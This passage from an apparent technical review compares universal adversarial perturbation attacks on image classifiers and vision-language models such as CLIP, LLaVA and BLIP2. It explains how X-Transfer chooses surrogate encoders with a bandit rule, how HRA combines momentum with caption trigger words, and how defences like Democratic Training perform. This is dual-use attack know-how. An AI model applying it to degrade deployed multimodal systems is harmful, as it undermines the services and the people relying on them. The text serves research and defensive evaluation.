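For vision-language models, which connect images with text, attackers have many more surrogates to choose from. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained on captioned images from the web to turn a matching image and caption into similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP can then perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying a photograph by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of class names, without any training on those classes. Other groups have published dozens of CLIP models with different designs and training data.

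Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed universal perturbations from pools of 16, 32 and 64 of these models. The attack minimises the similarity between an image's embeddings with and without the perturbation, as Cos-UAP does with class scores. This loss needs no labels or captions. The attack averages losses rather than embeddings, so the encoders can have embeddings of different dimensions.

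Running all 64 encoders at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer runs only a few. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to play while still learning how well each one pays. Each encoder $i$ gets the score

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of the similarity on that encoder, $n_i$ is the number of times the attack has chosen it, and $n$ is the total number of choices so far. A high $R_i$ means that the encoder still sees the original image, so the perturbation needs more work there. The square root favours encoders that the attack has rarely used, whose $R_i$ may be out of date.

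For example, suppose that after 100 choices the attack has used encoder A 40 times and encoder B 10 times, with similarities of 0.4 and 0.1. A's score is 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.88, and B's is 0.1 + 0.96 = 1.06. The attack picks B because it has used B less often, even though the perturbation already works better on B.

At each step, the attack selects the encoders with the highest scores, averages their losses on 1,024 ImageNet photographs and takes one sign step of 0.5/255. The budget is 12/255, slightly more than in the standard protocol. One pass through ImageNet gives about 1,250 steps.

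#### Results across data, models and tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP encoders outside the pools and on four open research models that generate text about images: OpenFlamingo-3B, LLaVA-7B, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2. They define the success rate as the relative loss of performance, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. This measure differs from the fooling ratio and can't be compared directly with the figures for ImageNet classifiers.

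| Encoders in the pool | Used at each step | Zero-shot classification | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 42.3% | 34.5% | 18.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 63.7% | 58.8% | 32.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 70.1% | 65.7% | 37.2% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 71.8% | 65.8% | 43.9% |

The classification column averages over eight datasets, seven of which were not used to compute the perturbation. With 64 encoders, the success rate ranged from 57.1% on STL-10, a set of everyday photographs, to 97.8% on CIFAR-100, and was 89.4% on German traffic signs. The best earlier attack in the comparison, C-PGC, averaged 51.6%. With one encoder, X-Transfer's simple loss does about as well as the earlier attacks built for CLIP, so its lead comes from the pool of encoders.

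The captioning column averages over the four text-generating models and uses CIDEr, which scores how well a caption agrees with captions people wrote for the same photograph. With 64 encoders, the loss in CIDEr ranged from 28.6% on MiniGPT-4 to 64.1% on BLIP2. Each increase in the pool strengthened the attack on captioning, but not always the attack on answering questions about images. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, the 64-encoder perturbation did less damage than the 32-encoder one to all four models. The 64-encoder perturbation reduced MiniGPT-4's accuracy by 4.0%, less than a perturbation from a single encoder did.

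The encoders that Huang and colleagues tested are not in the pools, but some have close relatives there. One tested encoder is a SigLIP model, a CLIP variant with a different training loss, trained on the WebLI dataset. The pools of 32 and 64 contain a larger SigLIP model trained on the same data. Another tested encoder is the largest MetaCLIP model, and only the pool of 64 includes smaller MetaCLIP models. Part of the improvement from bigger pools may therefore come from adding relatives of the tested encoders. A pool's size also overstates its variety, since the pool of 32 contains several pairs of snapshots, each pair taken one pass apart in the same training run.

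### HRA and ARG-Attack: changing the update and the loss

*Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduced HRA, which returns to a single surrogate and tries to improve the direction of each step. Its "future-aware momentum" combines three gradients:

$$\tilde g = g+\gamma_1\,g_{\text{past}}+\gamma_2\,g_{\text{future}}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the current perturbation and $g_{\text{past}}$ comes from the previous step. To get $g_{\text{future}}$, the attack takes a few trial steps on the current batch and averages the gradients from those steps. It then returns to the current perturbation and takes one sign step along $\tilde g$.

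SGA relies on its trial path far more than HRA does. On VGG16 it takes 100 trial steps, each on a newly drawn batch, and weights every gradient equally. HRA best balances performance and computation with two trial steps, both on the same batch, and uses $\gamma_1=0.9$ and $\gamma_2=0.1$. If the three gradients have similar sizes, the look-ahead contributes about a twentieth of the total. It can correct a step slightly, but it can't average over many batches as SGA does.

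The sign of the correction is also unclear. The paper's formula adds the future term, but its algorithm subtracts it, which would steer the step slightly away from the direction found along the trial path.

HRA changes the text as well, replacing one word in each caption with a fixed trigger word. The tests measure how often retrieval between images and captions fails. With a CLIP model as the surrogate, HRA's success rate averages 71.1% over four other CLIP models and two models of different designs, ALBEF and TCL. Removing one part at a time shows where that comes from:

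| Version of the attack | Mean success rate on six unseen models |
|---|---|
| Full HRA | 71.1% |
| Ordinary momentum instead of future-aware momentum | 68.0% |
| No momentum | 60.9% |
| Changed captions only | 51.3% |
| Perturbed images only | 45.9% |
| SGA (perturbed images only) | 25.0% |

Ordinary momentum accounts for 7.1 of the 10.2 points that future-aware momentum adds. The look-ahead adds the other 3.1, and two trial steps raise the training time from 229 to 553 seconds. These gains are means that leave out the surrogate because the paper's white-box figures are inconsistent. For full HRA, its tables list both 90.55% and 99.05% for the same test.

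SGA changes only the images, so the fair comparison is with the image-only version of HRA. That version scores 21 points higher, but it also uses augmented images and a loss that involves the captions, so the comparison can't show that HRA's gradients are better than SGA's.

Against the captioning model BLIP, HRA computed on CLIP lowered the CIDEr score from 131.4 to 106.6, while SGA lowered it to 120.5. With ALBEF as the surrogate, HRA lowered it to 108.2 and ETU, an older attack by the same group, lowered it to 109.3.

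Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, mainly change the loss. They argue that earlier attacks transfer poorly because their losses treat images and text symmetrically, though the two play different roles in these models. Their ARG-Attack combines three losses. The first turns the embedding of the perturbed image away from that of the original, as in X-Transfer. The second pulls the embeddings of all perturbed images towards a common centre, and the third disrupts the match between images and captions. The updates resemble Adam's.

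Ye and colleagues report that ARG-Attack is competitive with earlier methods in white-box tests and clearly better in transfer. The method changes both the loss and the update rule, so its better transfer may not be due to better gradients alone.

### Better gradients or more surrogates?

The tests with AlexNet and VGG16 allow a direct comparison. The table gives the mean fooling ratio on GoogLeNet, VGG19 and ResNet152, which were unseen in all of these runs.

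| Attack | VGG16 alone, original | VGG16 and AlexNet, original | VGG16 alone, re-run | VGG16 and AlexNet, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 58.2% | 66.1% | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| SGA | 65.2% | 68.6% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| DM-UAP | – | – | 67.1% | 69.7% |

In the original test, switching from SPGD to SGA on VGG16 gains 7.0 points, while keeping SPGD but adding AlexNet as a second surrogate gains 7.9. In the re-run, switching to SGA gains 7.4 points and adding AlexNet gains only 3.8, because SPGD balances the two surrogates poorly. DM-UAP on VGG16 alone does nearly as well as SGA on VGG16 and AlexNet together, so changing one network's weights helped about as much here as adding AlexNet.

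If an attacker's first surrogate is poor, adding a better one helps far more than switching to a better algorithm. An attacker who has only AlexNet reaches 42.4% with SPGD in the original test. Switching to SGA raises that to 48.3%, while adding VGG16 raises it to 66.1%.

Adding a second network doesn't always help. With 500 images, adding AlexNet to VGG16 lowered SPGD's mean on these three targets from 33.7% to 29.4% and raised SGA's from 53.0% to 56.9%, while DM-UAP's stayed at about 61%. SPGD had probably taken too few steps to fit even one network.

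The evidence from CLIP favours surrogates much more strongly. With a pool of 16 encoders, X-Transfer did about as well using one encoder per step as using all 16, and it took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0. With one encoder per step, it computes no more gradients than an attack on a single encoder, and the gradients are no more accurate. Changing the encoder from step to step is enough to raise the success rate from 48.4% to nearly 70%.

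The bandit rule for selecting encoders contributes little of that gain. When Huang and colleagues instead picked four of the 16 encoders at random for each step, the success rate was 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the bandit rule. Random choice from the same pool therefore accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points, although they call the reward in the bandit rule the main driver of X-Transfer's success.

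In these tests, the largest gain in transfer came from varied surrogates. The comparison with gradient methods is indirect, because HRA's 10.2-point gain from momentum and look-ahead was measured on a different task with a different metric. X-Transfer also takes plain sign steps without momentum, so better gradients might improve it further, but the two kinds of gain need not add up. In the original test with VGG16, SGA alone added 7.0 points and AlexNet alone added 7.9, but together they added only 10.4.

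## What attack strength should mean for a whole data distribution

The comparisons so far mostly rank attacks by the share of new images they fool. That share depends on two quantities, the perturbation's effect on the training images and the generalisation gap. Let $R_n(\delta)$ be the average loss on the $n$ training images and $R(\delta)$ the average loss over the whole distribution. Then

$$R(\delta)=R_n(\delta)-\big(R_n(\delta)-R(\delta)\big),$$

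where the expression in brackets is the gap. The attacker wants $R(\delta)$ to be high. A small gap helps only if the effect on the training images is large. A perturbation of zero has no gap on average, but it also has no effect. Random noise has no gap either, because nobody fitted it to the training images.

In the 2017 experiments, which used 10,000 training images, the fooling rate on held-out images was at most 1.9 points below the rate on training images across the six networks. Replacing the DeepFool loop with SPGD raised the fooling rate by about 14 points, far more than closing that gap could have. Most of the progress on the standard protocol must therefore have come from fooling more of the training images.

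With 500 training images, it is harder to tell whether an attack overfitted or took too few steps. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed DM-UAP, found that SPGD fooled ResNet152 on only 18.9% of new images. A fooling rate of 90% on the 500 training images would mean that SPGD overfitted, while 25% would mean that it took too few steps. The published tables cover only new images, so we can't tell which happened.

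### A theory of the gap

The gap is the main subject of a paper presented at AAAI in 2026 by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Stochastic Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Fixed Optimization Constraint and Ensured High-probability Transferability*. They call it the transferability gap and define it as

$$\tau=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_n(\hat\theta,\delta)-R(\theta,\delta)\big]\Big|.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the weights of the attacker's model and $\theta$ is those of the target. The expectation is over the training images, the weights and the attack's randomness. In a white-box test the two sets of weights are the same, and $\tau$ is the generalisation gap measured in loss.

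For attacks through a surrogate, Jin and colleagues assume that the surrogate and target have the same architecture. They state that using a surrogate can only add to the gap, and by at most a constant times the distance between the distributions of the two networks' weights. Both parts of this claim are doubtful. Suppose a perturbation has a training loss of 6.0 on the surrogate, and losses on new images of 5.5 on the surrogate and 5.8 on the target. The white-box gap is 0.5 and the gap on the target is 0.2, so a fragile target can make the gap smaller. The upper limit is doubtful because two networks trained by the same recipe from different random starts have the same distribution of weights. The distance is then zero, so the bound allows no extra gap, which is hard to believe when the attacker fits the perturbation to only one of the networks.

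The white-box part of the theory is on firmer ground. It uses algorithm stability, a standard tool for studying how well trained models generalise. The argument goes as follows:

1. Compute a perturbation $\delta$ from $n$ images.
2. Swap image $x_i$ for a fresh one and compute a second perturbation, $\delta^{(i)}$.
3. Since $x_i$ is new to $\delta^{(i)}$, the loss on $x_i$ under $\delta^{(i)}$ equals, on average, the loss on new images.
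4. If the loss never changes faster than a constant $L$ times the distance moved, the losses on $x_i$ under the two perturbations differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

Averaging over all the images gives

$$\tau\le\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\Pi_i\,\delta-\Pi_i\,\delta^{(i)}\big\|\Big],$$

where $\Pi_i$ clips the perturbation so that image $i$ stays within the valid pixel range. In other words, if swapping one image barely changes the perturbation, the attack can't have fitted that image closely.

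The converse doesn't hold, because two very different perturbations can work equally well. In the 2017 experiments, shuffling the training images produced nearly perpendicular perturbations for the same network. Two perpendicular perturbations that use the full budget at every pixel are about 70% as far apart as the budget allows. If swapping one image changes the computed perturbation as much as reshuffling does, the bound is close to its maximum even when the actual gap is tiny.

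### Does clipping shrink the perturbation?

Adding a perturbation can push a pixel's value below black or above white, so software has to clip it. Jin and colleagues argue that existing attacks lose strength because each step clips the perturbation to fit the current training image and stores the clipped version as the new perturbation.

With a budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel whose value is 4 in one training image can change by −4 to 10. If the same pixel is 250 in another image, it can change by −10 to 5, so only changes from −4 to 5 fit both images. If the pixel is pure black in one image and pure white in another, only a change of 0 fits both. Jin and colleagues prove that if such an attack converges, it converges to a perturbation that fits every training image, because a perturbation that has stopped changing must pass through every image's clipping unchanged. With thousands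 of photographs, the range of changes that fits all of them may be very small.

However, the argument doesn't apply to SGA as published. The projection in SGA's pseudocode keeps each perturbation value within the budget and doesn't depend on the images' pixel values. Jin and colleagues cite DM-UAP as an example of clipping to each image, but its printed update is $\min(\max(\delta,-\varepsilon),\varepsilon)$, which also depends only on the budget. Code for either attack may clip the perturbed image before passing it to the network, but this doesn't change the stored perturbation. The theorem also requires convergence, but sign steps of fixed size keep moving a pixel unless its gradient always pushes it against the same limit.

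As a remedy, Jin and colleagues propose a fixed "expected constraint", which averages the limits over all images. Suppose a pixel is black in 10% of images, white in another 10%, and at least 10 away from both extremes in the rest. The average limits are −9 and 9. This range is much wider than the single value 0, the only one within every image's limits, but narrower than the plain budget of −10 to 10. An attack that already clips only to the budget would therefore have a slightly narrower range if it switched to the expected constraint.

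The paper also claims that a perturbation within the expected constraint fits any image with high probability. Its bound on the chance of clipping away an amount $\varrho$ or more is

$$\Pr\big(\|v\|\ge\varrho\big)\le e^{-2\varrho^2/\varepsilon^2},$$

where $v$ is the part that the clipping removes. For one pixel this is a standard result. The paper then states the same bound for the whole image, and there it fails. Consider images whose pixels are all pure black or pure white, with equal probability. The expected constraint is −5 to 5, so a perturbation of +5 everywhere is allowed. At every white pixel, clipping removes all 5. Nearly every image has at least one white pixel, so clipping almost always removes at least half the budget somewhere. The bound puts that probability at no more than 61%. Ordinary photographs have fewer extreme pixels, so the practical harm may be small, but the guarantee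 as printed doesn't hold.

### SUAP and its bound

The attack that Jin and colleagues built on this theory, SUAP (stochastic universal adversarial perturbation), adds random noise to each gradient step:

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta L(x+\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}\;W\Big).$$

$W$ is Gaussian noise, $\eta$ is the step size, and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. $\Pi$ clips to the expected constraint. SGA sums gradients to reduce the effect of noise on each step it keeps, whereas SUAP adds noise on purpose.

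The noise is added so that two runs on nearly identical training sets end up close together. Jin and colleagues explain the intuition with both runs receiving the same noise, but in their proof the second run receives the mirror image of the first run's noise along the line between the two perturbations. Mirroring makes the distance between the perturbations fluctuate, so the two runs can meet, whereas identical noise would not affect that distance. The proof also assumes that the loss has smoothly changing gradients, and it ties the amount of noise to the number of training images, which must fall within a limited range.

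The resulting bound on stability falls exponentially at first and then rises with the square root of the number of steps, until it reaches a constant:

$$4\varepsilon\sqrt d\,L+2\varrho,$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This constant is worse than a bound that needs no theory. No two perturbations within the budget can be further apart than opposite corners of the allowed box, a distance of $2\varepsilon\sqrt d$. The stability term therefore never exceeds $2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,L$, whatever the algorithm. For a 224 by 224 colour image and a budget of 10/255, the trivial bound is about $30L$ and the late-stage bound for SUAP is about $61L+2\varrho$. The late-stage bound also doesn't shrink as the number of training images grows, although more images should make a perturbation generalise better.

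Earlier in a run, the bound can be lower than the trivial one for suitable constants, but the main text doesn't calculate it for any network. The main text also gives no fooling ratios and leaves measurements of SUAP's gap to an appendix. Jin and colleagues describe these measurements as consistent with their analysis and better than those of earlier methods, and they have published their code. Every attack within the budget stays below the late-stage bound, so doing so is no achievement for SUAP. A smaller gap would be more interesting, but we would also need to know SUAP's effect on the training images to tell whether it is a stronger attack.

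### What the fooling ratio leaves out

The loss on new images is therefore a better measure of strength than the gap. In practice, researchers instead use the fooling ratio, which has its own faults.

The fooling ratio counts every changed label as a success, even when the change corrects a mistake or replaces one wrong label with another. Suppose a classifier gets 70 of 100 images right, and a perturbation corrects ten of the 30 errors and changes no other labels. The fooling ratio is 10%, although accuracy has risen to 80%.

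The choice between fooling ratio and accuracy loss matters little for a strong attack on an undefended network. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) report both measures in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. A perturbation computed with DF-UAP changed 94.3% of VGG19's labels on ImageNet and cut its accuracy from 70% to 5.6%. After they modified the network to resist such attacks, the fooling ratio was 55.9%, and accuracy fell from about 63% on clean images to 36.9% under attack, a loss of about 26 points. More than half of the changed labels made no net difference to accuracy, so the fooling ratio alone would make the defence look much weaker than it was.

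The fooling ratio also averages over classes. With ten classes of equal size, one perturbation might fool the classifier on 80% of the images in each class, while another fools it on every image in eight classes and on none in the other two. Both have a fooling ratio of 80%, but the second is useless to an attacker whose images come only from those last two classes.

Something similar happened in the 2025 radio experiments, where an overall success rate of 90% came from 100% on nine transmitters and 0% on the tenth. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a single class on which the attack always failed would barely lower the average.

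Class-balanced perturbations, introduced in 2023, are a case where researchers acted on the problem and aimed for an even effect across classes. One way to write such a goal is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{c}\ \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\min\big(L(f(x_i+\delta),y_i),\,\beta\big),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $\beta$ is the cap on the loss. The attacker raises the loss of whichever class is doing best against the perturbation. This usually costs something on average. A perturbation that fools 95% of images in eight classes and 30% in two has an average of 82%, and a balanced goal would reject it in favour of 80% in every class. Balance can matter to defenders as well, because a network that trains against a perturbation that spares two classes gets little practice at defending them.

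Per-class rates on ImageNet are noisy because the validation set has only 50 images per class. If the true rate were 80% in every class, each measured rate would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, and the lowest of the 1,000 measured rates would typically be about 60%. A low percentile, or the average over the worst 100 classes, would be more stable than the rate for the single worst class.

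### Different goals for different attackers

No single measure suits everyone who might compute a universal perturbation.

| Measure | Whom it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | An attacker who needs a gradient to follow | A few images can dominate it unless each loss has a cap |
| Fooling ratio | A tester without correct labels, or one who cares about any change in output | Counts corrected mistakes as successes |
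| Error rate | An attacker who wants to disrupt a service, or the owner of that service | Includes mistakes the model makes without any attack |
| Success in the least affected class | An attacker who can't choose which classes will appear | Noisy when classes are small |
| Error in the most affected class | The owner of a system in which one class is critical | Noisy when classes are small |
| Targeted success | An attacker who needs one particular answer | Depends on the chosen target |

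The two class-based measures are the lowest and highest fooling rates among the classes. Suppose a perturbation fools a traffic-sign classifier on every stop sign but on no other sign. If there are ten equally common kinds of sign, the average fooling rate is 10%, the lowest is 0% and the highest is 100%. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier on every kind of sign would consider this perturbation weak, but it would be a disaster for a carmaker.

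Sun and colleagues measure targeted success as the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, excluding images that already belong to it. This is harder to achieve than untargeted fooling. With DF-UAP, the untargeted fooling ratio averaged 92% on three ImageNet networks (ResNet50, VGG19 and GoogLeNet), while targeted success averaged 67%.

The gap between two attacks can also depend on the goal. On the same three networks, SGA's targeted success averaged 72%, against 45% for sPGD, which Mummadi and colleagues developed in 2018. In the SGA paper's untargeted tests, the lead over the closely related SPGD was only 2.5 points. The baselines aren't identical, and Sun and colleagues picked eight target classes at random for each attack, so part of the 27-point lead may come from easier targets or weaker settings. Still, an attack with a small lead in fooling ratio may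 have a larger lead on a harder goal.

### Strength depends on the defence

Zhang and colleagues tested defences that clean images, including JPEG compression, DiffPure and NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations. The first row of the table gives their white-box results without a defence.

| Defence | SPGD | SGA | DM-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% |
| JPEG compression | 67.7% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
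| NRP | 49.4% | 49.7% | 50.9% |
| DiffPure | 37.8% | 37.8% | 39.7% |

JPEG compression widened SGA's lead over SPGD from 2.8 points to 10.9, assuming the tests with defences also used each network's own perturbation, as seems likely. Most of that came from three networks. SGA led by 21.3 points on VGG19 but trailed by 0.6 on AlexNet. SPGD's perturbations may rely more on fine detail that compression removes, though the fooling ratios can't show that. SGA was therefore much stronger than SPGD under JPEG compression, but the two attacks were nearly equal under two other defences, NRP and DiffPure.

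The cleaning itself may account for much of the remaining 37.8%. The table has no row for clean images put through the same defences, but under DiffPure all 15 combinations of attack and network fell between 36.0% and 41.0%. We would expect such a narrow range if the cleaning caused most of the changes. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DensePure, a related method, lowered accuracy on clean images by 12.1 points, so it must have changed at least 12% of the predicted labels without any attack.

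#### Democratic Training

Sun and colleagues developed a defence that changes the network's weights instead of cleaning its inputs. It starts from the observation that a universal perturbation tends to dominate the network's deeper layers. To measure this, they convert the outputs of a layer's neurons into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1 and calculate the entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is high when many neurons share the activity and low when a few dominate. It is 1.39 when four neurons each have 25% of the activity, and 0.17 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. Targeted universal perturbations lowered the entropy of deep layers well below its usual level.

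Democratic Training changes each clean image slightly, within the budget, to lower the entropy of a deep layer. It then fine-tunes the network to classify both the changed and the clean images correctly. The procedure never computes a universal perturbation. It needs at most 5% of the training data and took between 7 and 36 minutes per network.

Across seven networks and five datasets, the defense cut the targeted success of DF-UAP from 79.4% to 2.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 12.6% to 69.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 points. The targeted success of SGA, tested on six of the networks, fell from 79.0% to 2.9%.

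Those figures are for perturbations computed on the original network. When Sun and colleagues ran DF-UAP again on six repaired networks, targeted success averaged 23.6% and reached 40.9% on one of them. That is still far below the original level, but about eight times what the old perturbations achieved. SGA's 2.9% is therefore weak evidence about how an attacker with the repaired weights would do, and the paper has no such test for SGA.

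Repairing the network can also change the ranking of attacks. On ResNet50, DF-UAP had a targeted success rate of 71.4% before the repair, compared with 59.4% for sPGD and 51.2% for GAP. When the attacks were recomputed on the repaired network, sPGD ranked first at 16.5%, followed by DF-UAP at 11.5% and GAP at 1.1%. These results come from one network and eight targets.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who kept entropy up while computing the perturbation. One such perturbation left entropy at 7.07, close to the 7.1 of clean images, and still succeeded on 75.9% of images, compared with 76.4% without that constraint. So low entropy isn't necessary for a strong universal perturbation. The repaired network nevertheless resisted both perturbations, which suggests that the fine-tuning does more than correct unusual entropy.

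The defence works less well against untargeted attacks, where the average fooling ratio fell from 90.7% to 30.0%. These perturbations also came from the original networks. On VGG19, the entropy of the attacked images overlapped with that of clean ones, so the signal that Democratic Training relies on was weak.

In the same comparison, training with TRADES, an established form of per-input adversarial training, reduced targeted success to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Selective feature regeneration, which inserts extra units into the network, reduced targeted success to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points. The reported accuracies under attack are harder to use. The figure for TRADES is 81.6%, but the six networks averaged only about 81% on clean images before losing those 11 points, so the TRADES average presumably covers a different set of networks.

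#### Adversarially trained targets

Networks trained on per-input attacks can be very hard to fool with a universal perturbation from another model. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested a range of attacks that have no access to the target's weights. One was a universal perturbation computed without photographs on a standard WideResNet50-2. These are its fooling ratios on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

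| Budget | Standard ResNet50 | Adversarially trained ResNet50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 8/255 | 25.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 16/255 | 70.8% | 9.9% | 2.5% |

Swin-L, a transformer, was among the most robust networks available. How well the universal perturbation works also depends heavily on the budget. At 4/255, the value used by the public defence ranking RobustBench, it barely works even on the standard ResNet50, which has no defence.

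At 16/255, LGV, a strong per-input transfer attack, fooled the standard ResNet50 on 99.7% of images and the adversarially trained one on 15.2%. The universal perturbation trailed LGV by 29 points on the standard network but by only 5 on the adversarially trained one, because neither attack did well there.

Using an adversarially trained surrogate raised the success rate of most attacks against robust targets by at least 2 points, but the universal attack was one of two exceptions. Against a standard target, the robust surrogate cut the universal attack's success rate from 7.1% to 0.7%. Matching the surrogate to the defence therefore doesn't necessarily make a universal perturbation strong. Djilani and colleagues didn't test SGA, AT-UAP or DM-UAP, which might do better.

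#### The same architecture, trained differently

Even a target with no deliberate defence can affect the result. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared ResNet50 networks trained in different ways. One was supervised, meaning it learned from labelled images, and the others first learned general features without labels. Universal perturbations reduced the supervised network's accuracy by 50% of its original value. The equivalent loss was 38% for MoCoV3, one of the networks first trained without labels, and 77% for MoCoV1, an early version of the same method.

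These networks also differ in clean accuracy and data augmentation, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. But it shows that a table with one ResNet50 can't represent all networks with that architecture. The five standard networks differ in architecture but not in training method.

### Visibility against success

Most of these tests fix a budget and ask how much damage fits within it. An attacker may prefer to give up some success for a less visible pattern. Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, build this choice into the attack. They use a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines pairs of good ones by taking each pixel value from one parent or the other, and randomly changes a few values. Each candidate gets the score

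$$\Gamma(\delta)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ \|\delta\|-\varepsilon_g\big),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the misclassification rate. The limit $\varepsilon_g$ falls from 85 to 35 over the generations. Early candidates can be large, and later ones have to shrink or pay a penalty.

The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against success. With $\lambda=0.01$, exceeding the limit by 5 counts as much as losing 5 percentage points of misclassification. With $\lambda=0.001$, it counts only as much as losing half a point, so changing $\lambda$ can reverse the ranking of two candidates. The right value depends on how likely someone is to look at the image and what happens if they notice the perturbation, so it can't be determined from the data.

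After 64 generations, the perturbation lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6% on GoogLeNet, from 76.1% to 30.9% on ResNet50 and from 81.1% to 58.2% on the transformer ViT-B/16. The limit applies to the perturbation's overall length, so these results aren't directly comparable to results for a budget of 10/255 per pixel.

Wang and colleagues also present an example in which the perturbation became less visible while its misclassification score rose from 0.5156 to 0.5469. Those scores match 33 and 35 images out of 64, a difference of only two images. The algorithm also changes its batch of images during the run. The example supports the claim that the perturbation can shrink without losing much success, but it is too small to show that success increased.

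Plotting success against perturbation size would avoid having to choose $\lambda$. An attack whose curve is higher than another's at every size is stronger for any $\lambda$. If the curves cross, the better attack depends on how visible a perturbation the attacker can accept.

### What a fair comparison should report

A table of fooling ratios could support much firmer conclusions if it came with the following information:

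- **Budget.** Results at 4/255 and 8/255 as well as 10/255 would leave more room for attacks to differ, and would connect this literature with research on defended networks. The paper should say whether the budget limits each pixel or the overall length.
- **Training images.** Besides the number of images, the fooling ratio on those same images would separate a weak attack from one that overfits.
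- **Computation.** The number of image gradients allows a fair comparison between SPGD and SGA, provided that the baseline gets the same number and similar tuning. For an attack without gradients, the equivalent is the number of times it runs the network on an image.
- **Seeds.** If runs of each attack vary with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.6 points. A one-point lead could then easily be chance. The seeds should change the training images as well as their order.
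- **Labels and classes.** Accuracy before and after the attack would show how many changes did harm. The tenth and ninetieth percentiles of the per-class rates would show how evenly the attack works.
- **Unseen models.** The averages should leave out the surrogates and any network that the researchers used to choose settings. At least one target should differ in both design and training.
- **Defences.** Each defence needs a row for clean images and two rows for each attack, one with the original perturbation and one with a perturbation recomputed against the defended model.
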